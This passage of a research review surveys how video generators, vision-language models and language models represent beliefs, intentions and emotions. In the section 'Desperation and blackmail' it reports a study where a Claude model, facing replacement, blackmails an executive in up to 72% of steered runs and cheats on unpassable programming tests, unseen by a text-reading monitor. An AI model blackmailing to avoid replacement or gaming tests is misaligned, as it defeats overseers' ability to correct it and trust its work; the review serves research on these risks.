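| Hailuo 02 | 56.4% | 62.6% | 56.8% | 49.8% |
| Kling 2.5 Turbo | 52.2% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 44.6% |

Four open models scored between 27.6% and 48.3%. All eight generators date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These scores overstate social ability, because a video can score 60% for following the prompt, showing clear cues and looking plausible even if nobody in it behaves as expected. Ten people, some of them project members, rated 160 of the videos and were stricter than Gemini on expected behaviour and social sense but more lenient on the rest. Scores for single tasks are also unreliable. Sora 2 Pro got 100% for comforting someone in distress but 62% for helping someone who can't reach an object, and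 each score is based on at most nine videos.

Sora's and Veo's scores hold steady on prompts with few cues, and Peng and colleagues take this as a sign of real social inference. But they note that extra cues are hard to fit into a clip of five to ten seconds, which would lower the scores on the prompts meant to be easier. A generator may also have learned that someone in difficulty usually gets help, without representing what that person wants. A better test would change what the person wants while keeping the scene the same.

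Peng and colleagues judged the false-belief experiments too long for current generators and moved them to a separate set, so none of the 15 tasks involves a false belief. The main results therefore do not support their conclusion that even the strongest models fail at inferences about beliefs.

The gravity test in *PhysResponse*, where the best generator had an error of 73.5%, required one particular value, whereas many different actions count as helping. Sora's 80% therefore doesn't show that generators handle people better than gravity.

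### Social readings of physical scenes

A model could also make the opposite mistake and see social meaning where there is only physical contact. *VISTA* (Aparcedo, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two such tendencies in vision-language models. Models showing "semantic-intent inflation" read too much intention or emotion into a scene, and those showing "social-first bias" attend to identity and emotion at the expense of movement.

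The evidence for these tendencies is weak, though a safety monitor that had them might treat an accidental bump as an attack. *VISTA* gave 11 models nearly 12,000 video-description pairs, asked them to draw a box around the described person, animal or object in each frame, and scored each box by its overlap with the correct one. A misplaced box doesn't show why the model put it there, let alone that the model attributed an intention to anyone.

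The examples don't fill this gap. For the description "an adult leans on a white table on stage", the model CogVLM marked an adult, although the person at the table was a child. The simplest explanation is that it followed the word "adult". In another, CogVLM correctly marked "a man in a suit" running to a woman. Aparcedo and colleagues argue that it recognised the suit and ignored the running. That may be true, but matching clothes to a description is not a social interpretation.

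The benchmark is better evidence of a simpler problem, that models confuse similar things. The average overlap was 51.6% for interactions between a human and an animal but 31.1% for those between two animals. The strongest model, Qwen3-VL, did about as well on interactions between two people (66.2%) as on those between a person and an object (64.7%). To test for a social bias, researchers could show models matched clips of deliberate and accidental contact and count how often they call the accidents deliberate.

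### Goals and preferences

Infant studies have inspired tests of psychology as well as physics. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests whether a model expects agents to have goals and pursue them efficiently. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) describes one type of episode, in which an agent goes to a blue object instead of a red one eight times. In the test, it goes to the red one, which should be more surprising than going to the blue one again. Other episodes test whether the model expects preferences to differ between agents, or expects an agent to remove an obstacle on the way to its goal. *AGENT* (2021) uses 3D animations to test similar expectations, including how agents trade off effort against reward.

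There appear to be no published results on either benchmark for V-JEPA 2 or a current video generator. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold tested a different video transformer on BIB and found that it matched infants more closely than earlier recurrent networks did, but still made characteristic errors. The tests of surprise in V-JEPA, from Garrido and colleagues' original study to Xu and Cai's localised version, concern physical events.

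This gap weakens any comparison between intuitive physics and intuitive psychology in video models. V-JEPA succeeds at detecting physically impossible events, but there is no comparable result for psychology, and the lack of a test doesn't show that models lack the ability. Running the test would take some care, because the short memory that probably hurts models on IntPhys 2 would also keep them from remembering eight earlier trials.

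The closest recent results come from vision-language models. Treger and Ullman (2025) adapted a classic infant experiment by the psychologist Amanda Woodward in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*. In one kind of video, a living actor, such as a girl or a dog, moves to one of two targets. In the other, a pendulum pushes a lifeless object, such as a ball, towards one of the targets. The targets then swap places. The living actor should follow its goal to the new place, while the lifeless object should repeat its path.

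Treger and Ullman report accuracy for the two kinds of video separately. Converting their figures into how often people or models expected a move to the same object as before shows whether they treat the two kinds differently:

| | Living actor | Lifeless object | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human adults | 75% | 19% | 56 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 |
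| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 |

The first four models distinguish living actors from lifeless objects, unlike the last four. Both columns are needed to see this. Claude Opus 4.6 was 94% accurate on lifeless objects, but it also predicted that most living actors would return to the same place.

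These results don't settle whether video alone teaches a model about goals. All eight models learned from large amounts of text, which may well include descriptions of Woodward's experiment. The pendulum also distinguishes the videos with a lifeless object, so a model could learn which answer to give without any concept of a living thing. Newer models have since replaced even the strongest ones tested here.

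### Missing poses or missing minds

The shortfall in social perception may arise because vision models lack good information about pose and gaze, or because they have it but fail to infer what people want, believe and feel.

The pose study supports the first explanation for facing and, less strongly, for communicating. It can't explain everything, because Qin and Isik averaged positions over the whole clip, which discarded movement. They also expect that judging motives and intentions requires more than position and direction. For example, a playful fight and a real one may involve almost the same poses. The PHASE result is further evidence that pose isn't the whole explanation, since fine-tuning helped with shapes that have no faces or limbs.

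Evidence that models fail to make inferences about people is harder to interpret, because the models usually lack other information too. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which vision-language models had to infer a person's goal from what a wearable device recorded. Across 3,477 recordings from 348 people, they produced a relevant goal only 55% of the time. Larger models did better, and so did models given additional relevant information, such as sound or the person's digital activity. Some of the failures therefore came from missing context. For example, even perfect information about a person's poses would not be enough to tell why they opened a cupboard.

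To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need pairs of videos that end with the same poses but differ in what happened earlier. For example, a woman might reach for a drawer after watching someone move her keys into it, or after watching someone take them out. A model that tracks only poses would make the same prediction for both endings, while one that infers beliefs should predict that she will look for the keys only in the first case. The model would also need enough memory to retain the earlier event. Researchers have run this kind of test mostly on language models, using stories instead of videos.

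## Beliefs in language models

A story can state facts that a character does not know, so stories are a convenient way to test whether a model represents beliefs separately from facts.

### The false-belief task

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task to study theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs to others. In the best-known version, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Children must then say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally did not see Anne move the marble.

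The correct answer must match Sally's belief rather than the marble's actual location. If Sally had watched the marble being moved, a child who tracked only the marble's location would also answer correctly. A complete test still needs that true-belief version as a control, because a model could pass every false-belief story by always naming the marble's first location.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes two influential early results. Kosinski (2024) found that GPT-4 solved about as many of 40 newly written false-belief tasks as six-year-olds do. Ullman (2023) made small changes to false-belief stories so that the character's belief was no longer false. In one original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and believes it contains chocolate. In the changed version, the bag is transparent, so the person can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed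 many of the original stories but missed that the belief was different in the changed ones.

### Early probing results

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on single attention heads to tell whether a statement matched the beliefs of a story's protagonist, and whether it matched those of an "oracle" who knows everything in the story. Many heads encoded the oracle's beliefs. Probes for the protagonist's beliefs did no better than a baseline on most heads, but some heads encoded both.

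Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) then found that such representations are structured but sensitive to prompt wording (summarised in Steele, Wen and Han, 2026, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*). Editing the activations could correct the resulting errors.

These studies showed that beliefs can be decoded, but not how a model computes them or whether it uses the same computation for things other than beliefs. Later researchers swapped activations between matched stories to trace the computation step by step, and some added control stories that involved no minds.

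### Looking up what a character knows

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied how Llama-3-70B answers questions about very short stories. In a typical one, Bob fills a jar with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model finds the answer in four steps:

1. It marks each character, object and drink by its order in the story. Bob, the jar and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second.
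2. It copies the markers for the character and the object to the token for the drink. The activations for "coffee" now contain "second character" and "second object" alongside "second drink".
3. It copies the markers for Carla and the cup from the question to the last token of the prompt. Attention finds the drink with matching markers and brings back its own marker, "second drink".
4. It uses that marker to find the second drink in the story and fetch the word "coffee".

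Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks. The marker in step 3 works like a coat-check ticket, which shows where an item is without describing it.

The best evidence for the marker comes from copying activations between stories. In a second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. The researchers copied the last token's activations from this story into the first one. Copying them after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", so by then the model had already retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. A marker for "first drink" explains this, because beer is the first drink in the story that received the activations. The effect was consistent across 80 pairs of stories, and it is much more convincing than a high probe score because the proposed mechanism predicts a specific wrong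 answer.

Some stories also include a sentence about whether one character can see the other. If Carla can see Bob, a third lookback connects the question to that sentence and gives the model access to what Bob did. Prakash and colleagues are less sure exactly what this lookback retrieves. They report similar mechanisms in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B, and that the account also applies to BigToM, a separate set of stories.

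In the main stories, however, nobody has a false belief. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or doesn't, and if not, the correct answer is "unknown". The model could use the same markers to answer a question about who filled the cup, without any concept of belief.

### Selecting between belief and fact

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses prompts in which a person's belief conflicts with the facts. One reads, "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model should answer "blue" when asked what color Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what color it is.

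Steele and colleagues found two small sets of directions that change the model's answer when swapped between prompts. One set, the slot, holds a colour. Directions trained to control the believed colour had 87 to 95% of their full effect on the real colour too, so the slot doesn't distinguish belief from fact. The other set, the router, sits at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. When the researchers inserted the belief router from a prompt about another object in another colour, the model always switched to the colour Anna believed was real, not the colour from the other prompt.

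The model also uses the router without any such insertion. Removing the router from OLMo-2-7B cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A probe could easily have pointed to the wrong place, because a linear probe at the colour word perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, even though the slot that controls the answer there works the same way for both.

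In Anna's case the text states the belief. In other prompts the model has to infer it from what a character saw. For example, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 99% of cases when the prompt changed whom Carol saw. The researchers randomised the order of events, so repeating the last colour would not have worked. Three models with 7 billion parameters solved this task reliably, but three with 3 billion did not.

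In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele and colleagues report that a router trained on one kind of context also works on others, including beliefs, fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, so it is not specific to belief. The experiments used models with about 3 billion parameters, and the main one, Qwen2.5-3B, was among those that failed to infer Carol's belief reliably. The result therefore applies to beliefs stated in the text and may not extend to beliefs a model has to infer.

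### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested inferred beliefs against controls without minds. They wrote matched prompts of three types and tested them mainly on Qwen2.5-14B:

- **Belief:** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off. Bob then moves it to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
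- **Photograph:** A photographer takes a picture of the truck on Elm Avenue, and then Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show the truck?
- **Code:** The Python command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate copy of the list `a`. The program then changes an item in `a`. What is that item in `b`?

In all three prompts, a record keeps an old value after the original has changed. Each also has a version in which the record is up to date because Alice watches the move, the photographer arrives after the move, or the program uses `b = a`, which makes `b` a second name for the same list.

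Sahin and colleagues then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a donor prompt to a target prompt. Suppose that in the target, Alice watches the truck move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, while in the donor, it moves from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane after she has left. The answer is Elm Avenue in both. Copying a head that carries only the answer should therefore change nothing, but copying one that indicates that the record is outdated should push the model towards Juniper Lane, the truck's old location in the target. In other pairs, the record is outdated in both prompts and only the answer differs, which reveals the heads that retrieve the answer.

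The two searches found largely different heads. The heads that respond to outdated records are mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that retrieve the answer are in layers 36 to 46. When both properties changed at once, each head's effect was close to the sum of its two separate effects (correlation 0.98). Gemma-2-27B showed the same pattern.

Mostly the same attention heads responded to outdated records in all three domains. Across the model's 1,920 heads, their effects correlated at 0.90 between belief and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between belief and photographs. These correlations come mainly from a few heads, since only 49 had a statistically significant effect in the belief stories.

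The same head could still send different signals in different domains. To test this, Sahin and colleagues took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date prompts in one domain and used this direction to steer 22 heads in another. They measured the effect in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens. On belief prompts, directions from photographs produced a shift of 23.2 logits towards the alternative answer, compared with 20.9 for those from belief prompts and 15.6 for those from code. Shuffling the directions among the heads reduced the shift to 1 logit or less.

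The table shows each effect as a percentage of the effect that the domain's own direction had.

| Prompts steered | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The signal is therefore only partly shared. Photographs can stand in for beliefs, but code directions have little effect on photographs.

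A large shift in logits doesn't always change the answer. In a separate experiment, Sahin and colleagues steered all the activations at one layer instead of single heads. On false-belief prompts, this shifted the scores by 13.5 logits on average, but the model switched to the other location in only 5% of cases. Steering true-belief prompts in the opposite direction produced the other location in 31% of cases.

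The stories always mention the outdated location first, so the heads could be tracking position in the text. Sahin and colleagues checked this with code prompts in which the correct answer always appeared at the same position, and the heads' effects were nearly as large as before.

### False belief or outdated record

These interventions show that the model uses the signal to answer questions about beliefs, but what the signal represents is less clear. It could represent that Alice is mistaken, which fits only the belief stories, or that a record no longer matches the original, which also fits a photograph or a Python list.

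One could object that a false belief is just a record that doesn't match the world. A general mechanism isn't necessarily a shortcut, since Alice does go to Elm Avenue because her information is out of date. A model might build the concept of belief from three general parts, which represent the person, the content of the belief and whether that content is still true. Prakash and colleagues' order markers could supply the first two.

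Beliefs also combine with desires to produce actions, and people have beliefs about each other's beliefs. The food truck question asks what Alice would do, but she has only one goal, so a model can answer correctly by naming the location in her outdated record. Sahin and colleagues didn't test desires, nested beliefs or cases where several people have different information.

A story in which the truck moves twice would be a harder test. If Alice misses both moves and Bob misses only the second, both have outdated information, but Alice should look in the original location and Bob in the second. A signal that only marks information as outdated can't distinguish them, so the model would also have to represent whose information it is. Researchers could then try to change the model's answer about Alice without changing its answer about Bob.

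The distinction matters for a rule against deception because a monitor that used only this signal could not distinguish a deceived person from an old photograph.

### Evidence for a shared social capacity

Sahin and colleagues did not rule out mechanisms specific to reasoning about minds. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar difference in language models.

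Tsvilodub and colleagues compared activations for stories that require reasoning about minds with activations for control stories, including some about outdated photographs. In each of 20 models, they set to zero up to 1% of the units, those whose activations differed most between the two kinds of story. This lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks and on tasks about what a speaker means beyond the literal words more than zeroing the same number of units that didn't respond to the difference. Scores on general language tests showed no clear drop. They take this as suggestive evidence that models reuse representations of mental states across social tasks.

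The effect specific to the selected units was small. Zeroing them lowered theory-of-mind performance by 0.25 on the scale of the statistical analysis, only 0.06 more than zeroing the control units did. This difference was clear for only some of the story sets used to select units. The analysis did not establish that the damage was greater for speaker meaning than for general language.

Zeroing the selected units also reduced performance on entity tracking, which means following which object is where, about as much as on the social tasks. This fits the lookback account, in which answering a question about a belief requires the model to keep track of characters and objects. The selected units may therefore support a general tracking ability that social tasks require, although the results are also compatible with a shared social capacity.

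### Beliefs in models that also see

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, extended belief probing to models that take both video and text. Their dataset, GridToM, shows two agents moving between rooms on a small grid. When an agent closes a door, it can no longer see what happens on the other side. Every false-belief story has a true-belief counterpart, and a model gets credit for "both" only if it answers correctly on both stories.

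| Model | Input | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Video and text | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | Video and text | 6.2% | 100% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video and text | 26.6% | 97.0% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 14.2% | 100% | 14.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Text | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 84.4% | 100% | 84.4% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Text | 100% | 100% | 100% |

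GPT-4o and Llama nearly always answered as if the character had missed the change, even when the character knew about it. They would have received perfect scores on a benchmark with only false-belief stories. Doubao answered both versions of every story correctly, so the task can be solved from the text.

In the open models Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-Next-Video, linear probes could separate correct from incorrect accounts of the agents' beliefs in many attention heads, from the middle layers onward. Steering the best of these heads raised Qwen's true-belief score from 26.6% to 60.4% without lowering its false-belief score. Its score for getting both right rose only to 31.2%, and LLaVA's rose from 0.8% to 22.0%. Guessing each answer at random would get both right 25% of the time, so although steering reduced a strong bias, it did not make belief tracking reliable.

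The labels make the probing result harder to interpret. An account counted as incorrect if it drew the wrong conclusion or used the wrong agent's view of events. A head could therefore score well by detecting a mismatch between the account and the video, without encoding what any particular agent believes.

### Altered stories

GPT-4o has also done very badly on stories written to be difficult. Sahin and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Sclar and colleagues varied who enters, leaves, talks and moves objects, then searched for the combinations that were hardest for models. GPT-4o got 9% of these right and Llama-3.1-70B got none. Because the search selected for failure, these figures don't show how often the models fail on ordinary stories. Adults also sometimes fail altered stories.

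Small changes in wording can cause errors. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested open models with up to 13 billion parameters on 192 stories about a moved object. Some stories ended with words such as "Dave thinks the book is in the", and others with "Dave looks for the book in the". After the first stage of training, the two larger Olmo2 models beat chance on false beliefs only when the ending contained "thinks". With "looks for", they were systematically wrong, although later training markedly improved the largest model.

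The word "thinks" made the largest model more likely to attribute a false belief to someone who had watched the object being moved. The model seems to have learned that writers tend to use the word when someone is mistaken. It also made errors about the character who had moved the object and must know where it is. Its answers about that character shifted depending on what the other character knew, so it did not reliably distinguish what each of them knew.

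Models from the older Pythia family stayed at chance on these stories, whatever their size. Yet *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in Pythia that form during training as the model gets better at questions about beliefs. Those questions state the beliefs, whereas Rivière and colleagues' stories require the model to infer them from what a character saw. A model may have heads that help it report a stated belief long before it can infer an unstated one.

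Training can make belief tracking more robust. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) changed single words in stories, such as "like" to "dislike", to flip the correct answer. In two comparisons, accuracy fell by 17.1% and 14.1% for models trained on example answers, but by 7.9% and 4.7% for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Most of the remaining errors came from edits that left the correct answer ambiguous.

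There appear to be no published results on altered false-belief stories for the leading models of late 2026. GPT-4o is several generations old, so its failures are weak evidence about them. The closest recent evidence comes from *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-5 played games against computer opponents that adapted to its choices. It did about as well as people in a game between an employee and an inspector, and better than people at a version of rock-paper-scissors, where it adjusted its strategy to how sophisticated the opponent was. These games test whether a model can predict an opponent from past moves, so they don't show whether it would notice that a bag in a story is transparent and that a character can therefore see what's inside.

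## Intentions, emotions and animacy in language models

In a false-belief story, the plot determines what each character believes. Intentions and emotions are harder to label, because the same events are often consistent with several. Most of the experiments therefore use texts written to state or strongly suggest a single one.

### Praise or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) tested whether language models represent which response a sender wants to something they made, congratulations or a list of flaws. For each of 60 objects, Kwon used two messages (120 in total) with the same ending, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In one opening the sender is proud of the work, and in the other the sender asks for blunt criticism. Kwon used eight wordings of each wish.

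Linear probes classified messages using Qwen2.5-3B's activations just before it replied. Each probe was trained on seven pairs of wordings and tested on messages with the eighth. Accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24 of 36. A classifier that used word counts scored 48%, which is chance. The probe also reached 100% in five other models and 99% in two models not yet trained as assistants.

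The probe might detect only that the sender is asking for something, since only the critical version contains a request. In a further test, both versions contained a request, one to celebrate the work and the other to be blunt about it. The probes' best accuracy was still 96 to 100% in the four models tested, compared with 69% for word counts.

However, word counts are a weak baseline here. They treat "proud" and "pleased" as unrelated, so they can't generalize to new wordings even when the meaning is obvious. Static word vectors, which give similar words similar numbers, would be a stronger baseline. The 120 messages also share only 16 openings, so the perfect score amounts to eight successful transfers to new wording.

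### Replies that miss the wish

Although the probe could always read the wish, Qwen2.5-3B honoured a wish for recognition in only 65% of its replies. In the others it offered feedback that nobody had asked for. Kwon then steered each model towards "recognition":

| Model | Wish honoured by default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
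| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The last three models show no clear failure, so the gap between representing the wish and acting on it is not general. The gap is also only partial in the first three models, which offered feedback in 35 to 43% of their replies to people who wanted recognition and 68 to 80% of their replies to people who wanted criticism. The wish therefore affects their replies, whereas energy had no consistent effect on the next-state predictions of Liao and Cao's pendulum network.

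The steering result is less secure than the jump to 98% suggests. Kwon compared steering towards criticism with steering towards recognition on 24 messages to Qwen2.5-3B, and measured the difference in how many replies contained feedback. The learned direction produced a difference of 14 replies, and the most effective of 48 random directions produced a difference of 13. For Qwen2.5-7B, the differences were 16 and 15.

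Steering towards recognition also removed feedback that people had requested. In the two smaller Qwen models, the share of replies to these requests that contained feedback fell from 77–80% to 7–12%. This drop is consistent with steering replacing one represented wish with another, but also with steering merely suppressing feedback. Kwon argues for the first explanation because the steering direction is nearly orthogonal to a direction that predicts whether a reply contains feedback.

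### Wishes left unstated

In a harder version, the sender never says what kind of reply they want. A birthday present for the sender's mother suggests they want appreciation, while a portfolio piece suggests they want scrutiny. Probes identified the implied preference with 87 to 95% accuracy across the six models, compared with 65% for word counts.

A birthday present is also a warmer subject than a portfolio, so the probes could have been detecting warmth. To check, Kwon combined each wish with both a warm and a neutral context. Probes trained on the warm messages and tested on the neutral ones scored 83% in Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, where chance is 50%. Kwon concludes that the probes detect intent rather than warmth, which the Qwen result supports much better than the Llama result.

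Kwon assigned the labels when writing the messages, and they are also open to question. For example, someone making a present for her mother may well want to hear about its flaws before she wraps it.

Two other contrasts gave mixed results. Probes distinguished people who wanted to vent from people who wanted a solution with 97 to 100% accuracy, but word counts alone reached 79%. When people wanted either support or practical help but never said which, the probes scored 71 to 86% and word counts scored 57%. Steering failed its control on this contrast because random directions changed the replies as much as the learned direction did.

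All three contrasts concern the kind of reply a person wants, so they don't test whether a model represents what someone plans to do to somebody else. The largest model Kwon steered has 14 billion parameters.

### Intent to harm

Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, studied motives that matter more for safety. In their main scenario, a physician named Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. Dr Bauer either keeps quiet or reports it. The language model Gemma 4 12B rated how far Dr Bauer acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm someone.

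Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on texts about 70 everyday events, in versions that differ only in the stated reason for the action. They then put the probe's reading and the model's own rating on one scale. A value of 1 is the level for texts that state the motive, and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. When Dr Bauer reports the fraud within the clinic, the values are:

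| Motive | Probe's reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The model rates intent to harm as low, and the probe finds little sign of it inside the model, so there is no evidence that the model internally represents harmful intent that its ratings leave out. For duty and concern for others, the model's ratings are well above the probe's readings.

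When people explained a similar case in their own words, 8.5 to 16.3% of their answers named a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, compared with at most 1% of the model's. After Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge, this motive appeared in 55 to 93% of the model's answers. The whistleblowers are fictional and the original stories never state their motives, so the difference doesn't show that people are right and the model is wrong.

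The harm probe worked in the clinical setting as well as on everyday events. It read 0.90 to 1.01 when the text stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague, and a grudge raised its reading by 0.24. The self-interest probe did worse. A sentence about the two physicians competing for a position raised the model's rating of self-interest by 0.50 but the probe's reading by only 0.03. A low reading from this probe is therefore weak evidence that the model does not represent a self-interested motive.

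Steering did not isolate the intent to harm either. Pushing the activations along the harm direction raised the harm rating to the human average, but it did almost the same to self-interest and also raised concern for others. The direction therefore has a causal influence on all three ratings.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive study of emotions comes from the AI company Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a direction for each of 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5:

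1. For every emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who feels it, without using the word itself.
2. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the 50th token.
3. They subtracted the average over all emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the main directions in which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

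The resulting directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, raised the activation along the "terrified" direction in the later layers. The user is cheerful in both versions, so the direction reflects the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

The directions mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. If a text describes a calm person and an angry one, the "calm" direction becomes active again when the text returns to the calm person. In dialogues, the model uses one set of directions for the speaker's emotions and a nearly orthogonal set for the other party's, regardless of which of them is the AI.

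Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. It identified the correct emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83% of the time, depending on the kind of dialogue. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores contained little emotion. The probe had probably learned patterns specific to its training dialogues, which testing on held-out dialogues alone would not have revealed.

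### Desperation and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion directions affect behaviour. They first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time.

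They then used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They tested an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often identified the scenario as a test. The steering strength was 5% of the typical activation size.

| Steering | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
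| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |

Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend simply on whether an emotion is pleasant.

Steering towards "desperate" also increased cheating on programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when steered strongly away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time when steered strongly towards it. In one example, the steered model cheated although nothing it wrote sounded desperate, so a monitor that read only the text would have missed the cause.

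### Representing an emotion and having one

A model has to represent grief to predict what a grieving character will do next, but it doesn't have to feel grief. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean behaviour that resembles that of a person feeling an emotion and that depends on the model's representations of emotion. They take no position on whether the model feels anything. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, quotes their advice to treat the results as evidence about emotion concepts, not experience.

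*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) questions even the weaker claim. Stories about desperate people usually also describe desperate situations, such as an eviction or a deadline, and the method cannot separate the emotion from the situation. Sofroniew and colleagues concede that details of the settings may partly confound their directions. The Tylenol result fits the objection well, since the dose is dangerous but nobody in the conversation is afraid.

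Stories in which a character's emotion doesn't match his situation would help to settle this. For example, a man may despair over his debts without knowing that he has just won the lottery. A direction for the emotion should be active when the story describes his state of mind, while a direction for the situation should not. The distinction affects prediction because what the man does next depends on his feelings and beliefs, not on a win he doesn't know about.

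### Emotions in other models and in faces

In Claude, the direction along which the 171 emotions differ most orders them roughly from unpleasant to pleasant, and it correlates with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.81. A second direction correlates at 0.66 with intensity, which separates rage from gloom. Several groups have looked for the same arrangement in other models.

Pleasantness replicates well. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models, and *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar organisation in three others. Intensity is less stable. In the first paper, its correlation was at most 0.21 when one model wrote the stories and 0.45 when the other did.

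Much of this arrangement may come from the words in the stories. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B and found a correlation of 0.72 for pleasantness. The model's initial vectors for each token, before it processes any context, already gave 0.48. For intensity, the correlation grew from 0.18 to 0.67, so the network contributed more. However, Hollowell does not count intensity as replicated, because the correlation appeared only with all 171 emotions and in late layers.

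These correlations show that a model arranges emotion concepts as people do, but not that it recognises what a particular person feels. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues tested whether the models use the directions.

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, address both questions more directly. They extracted directions for six emotions from stories and from images in three models that process text and pictures. They then steered the models by adding one of these directions to a model's activations as it processed a photograph of a face. In Qwen3-VL, adding the direction for an emotion made the model far more likely to name that emotion and less likely to name the others, while adding random directions had almost no effect. In one test, steering changed the named emotion for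 47% of the faces and the named gender for 2%.

Emotion directions from stories worked about as well on faces as directions from images. This is good evidence that the concept carries over to new conditions. Xing and colleagues also found that removing the emotion directions from the activations impaired recognition much more than removing random ones. The models therefore rely on these directions even without steering.

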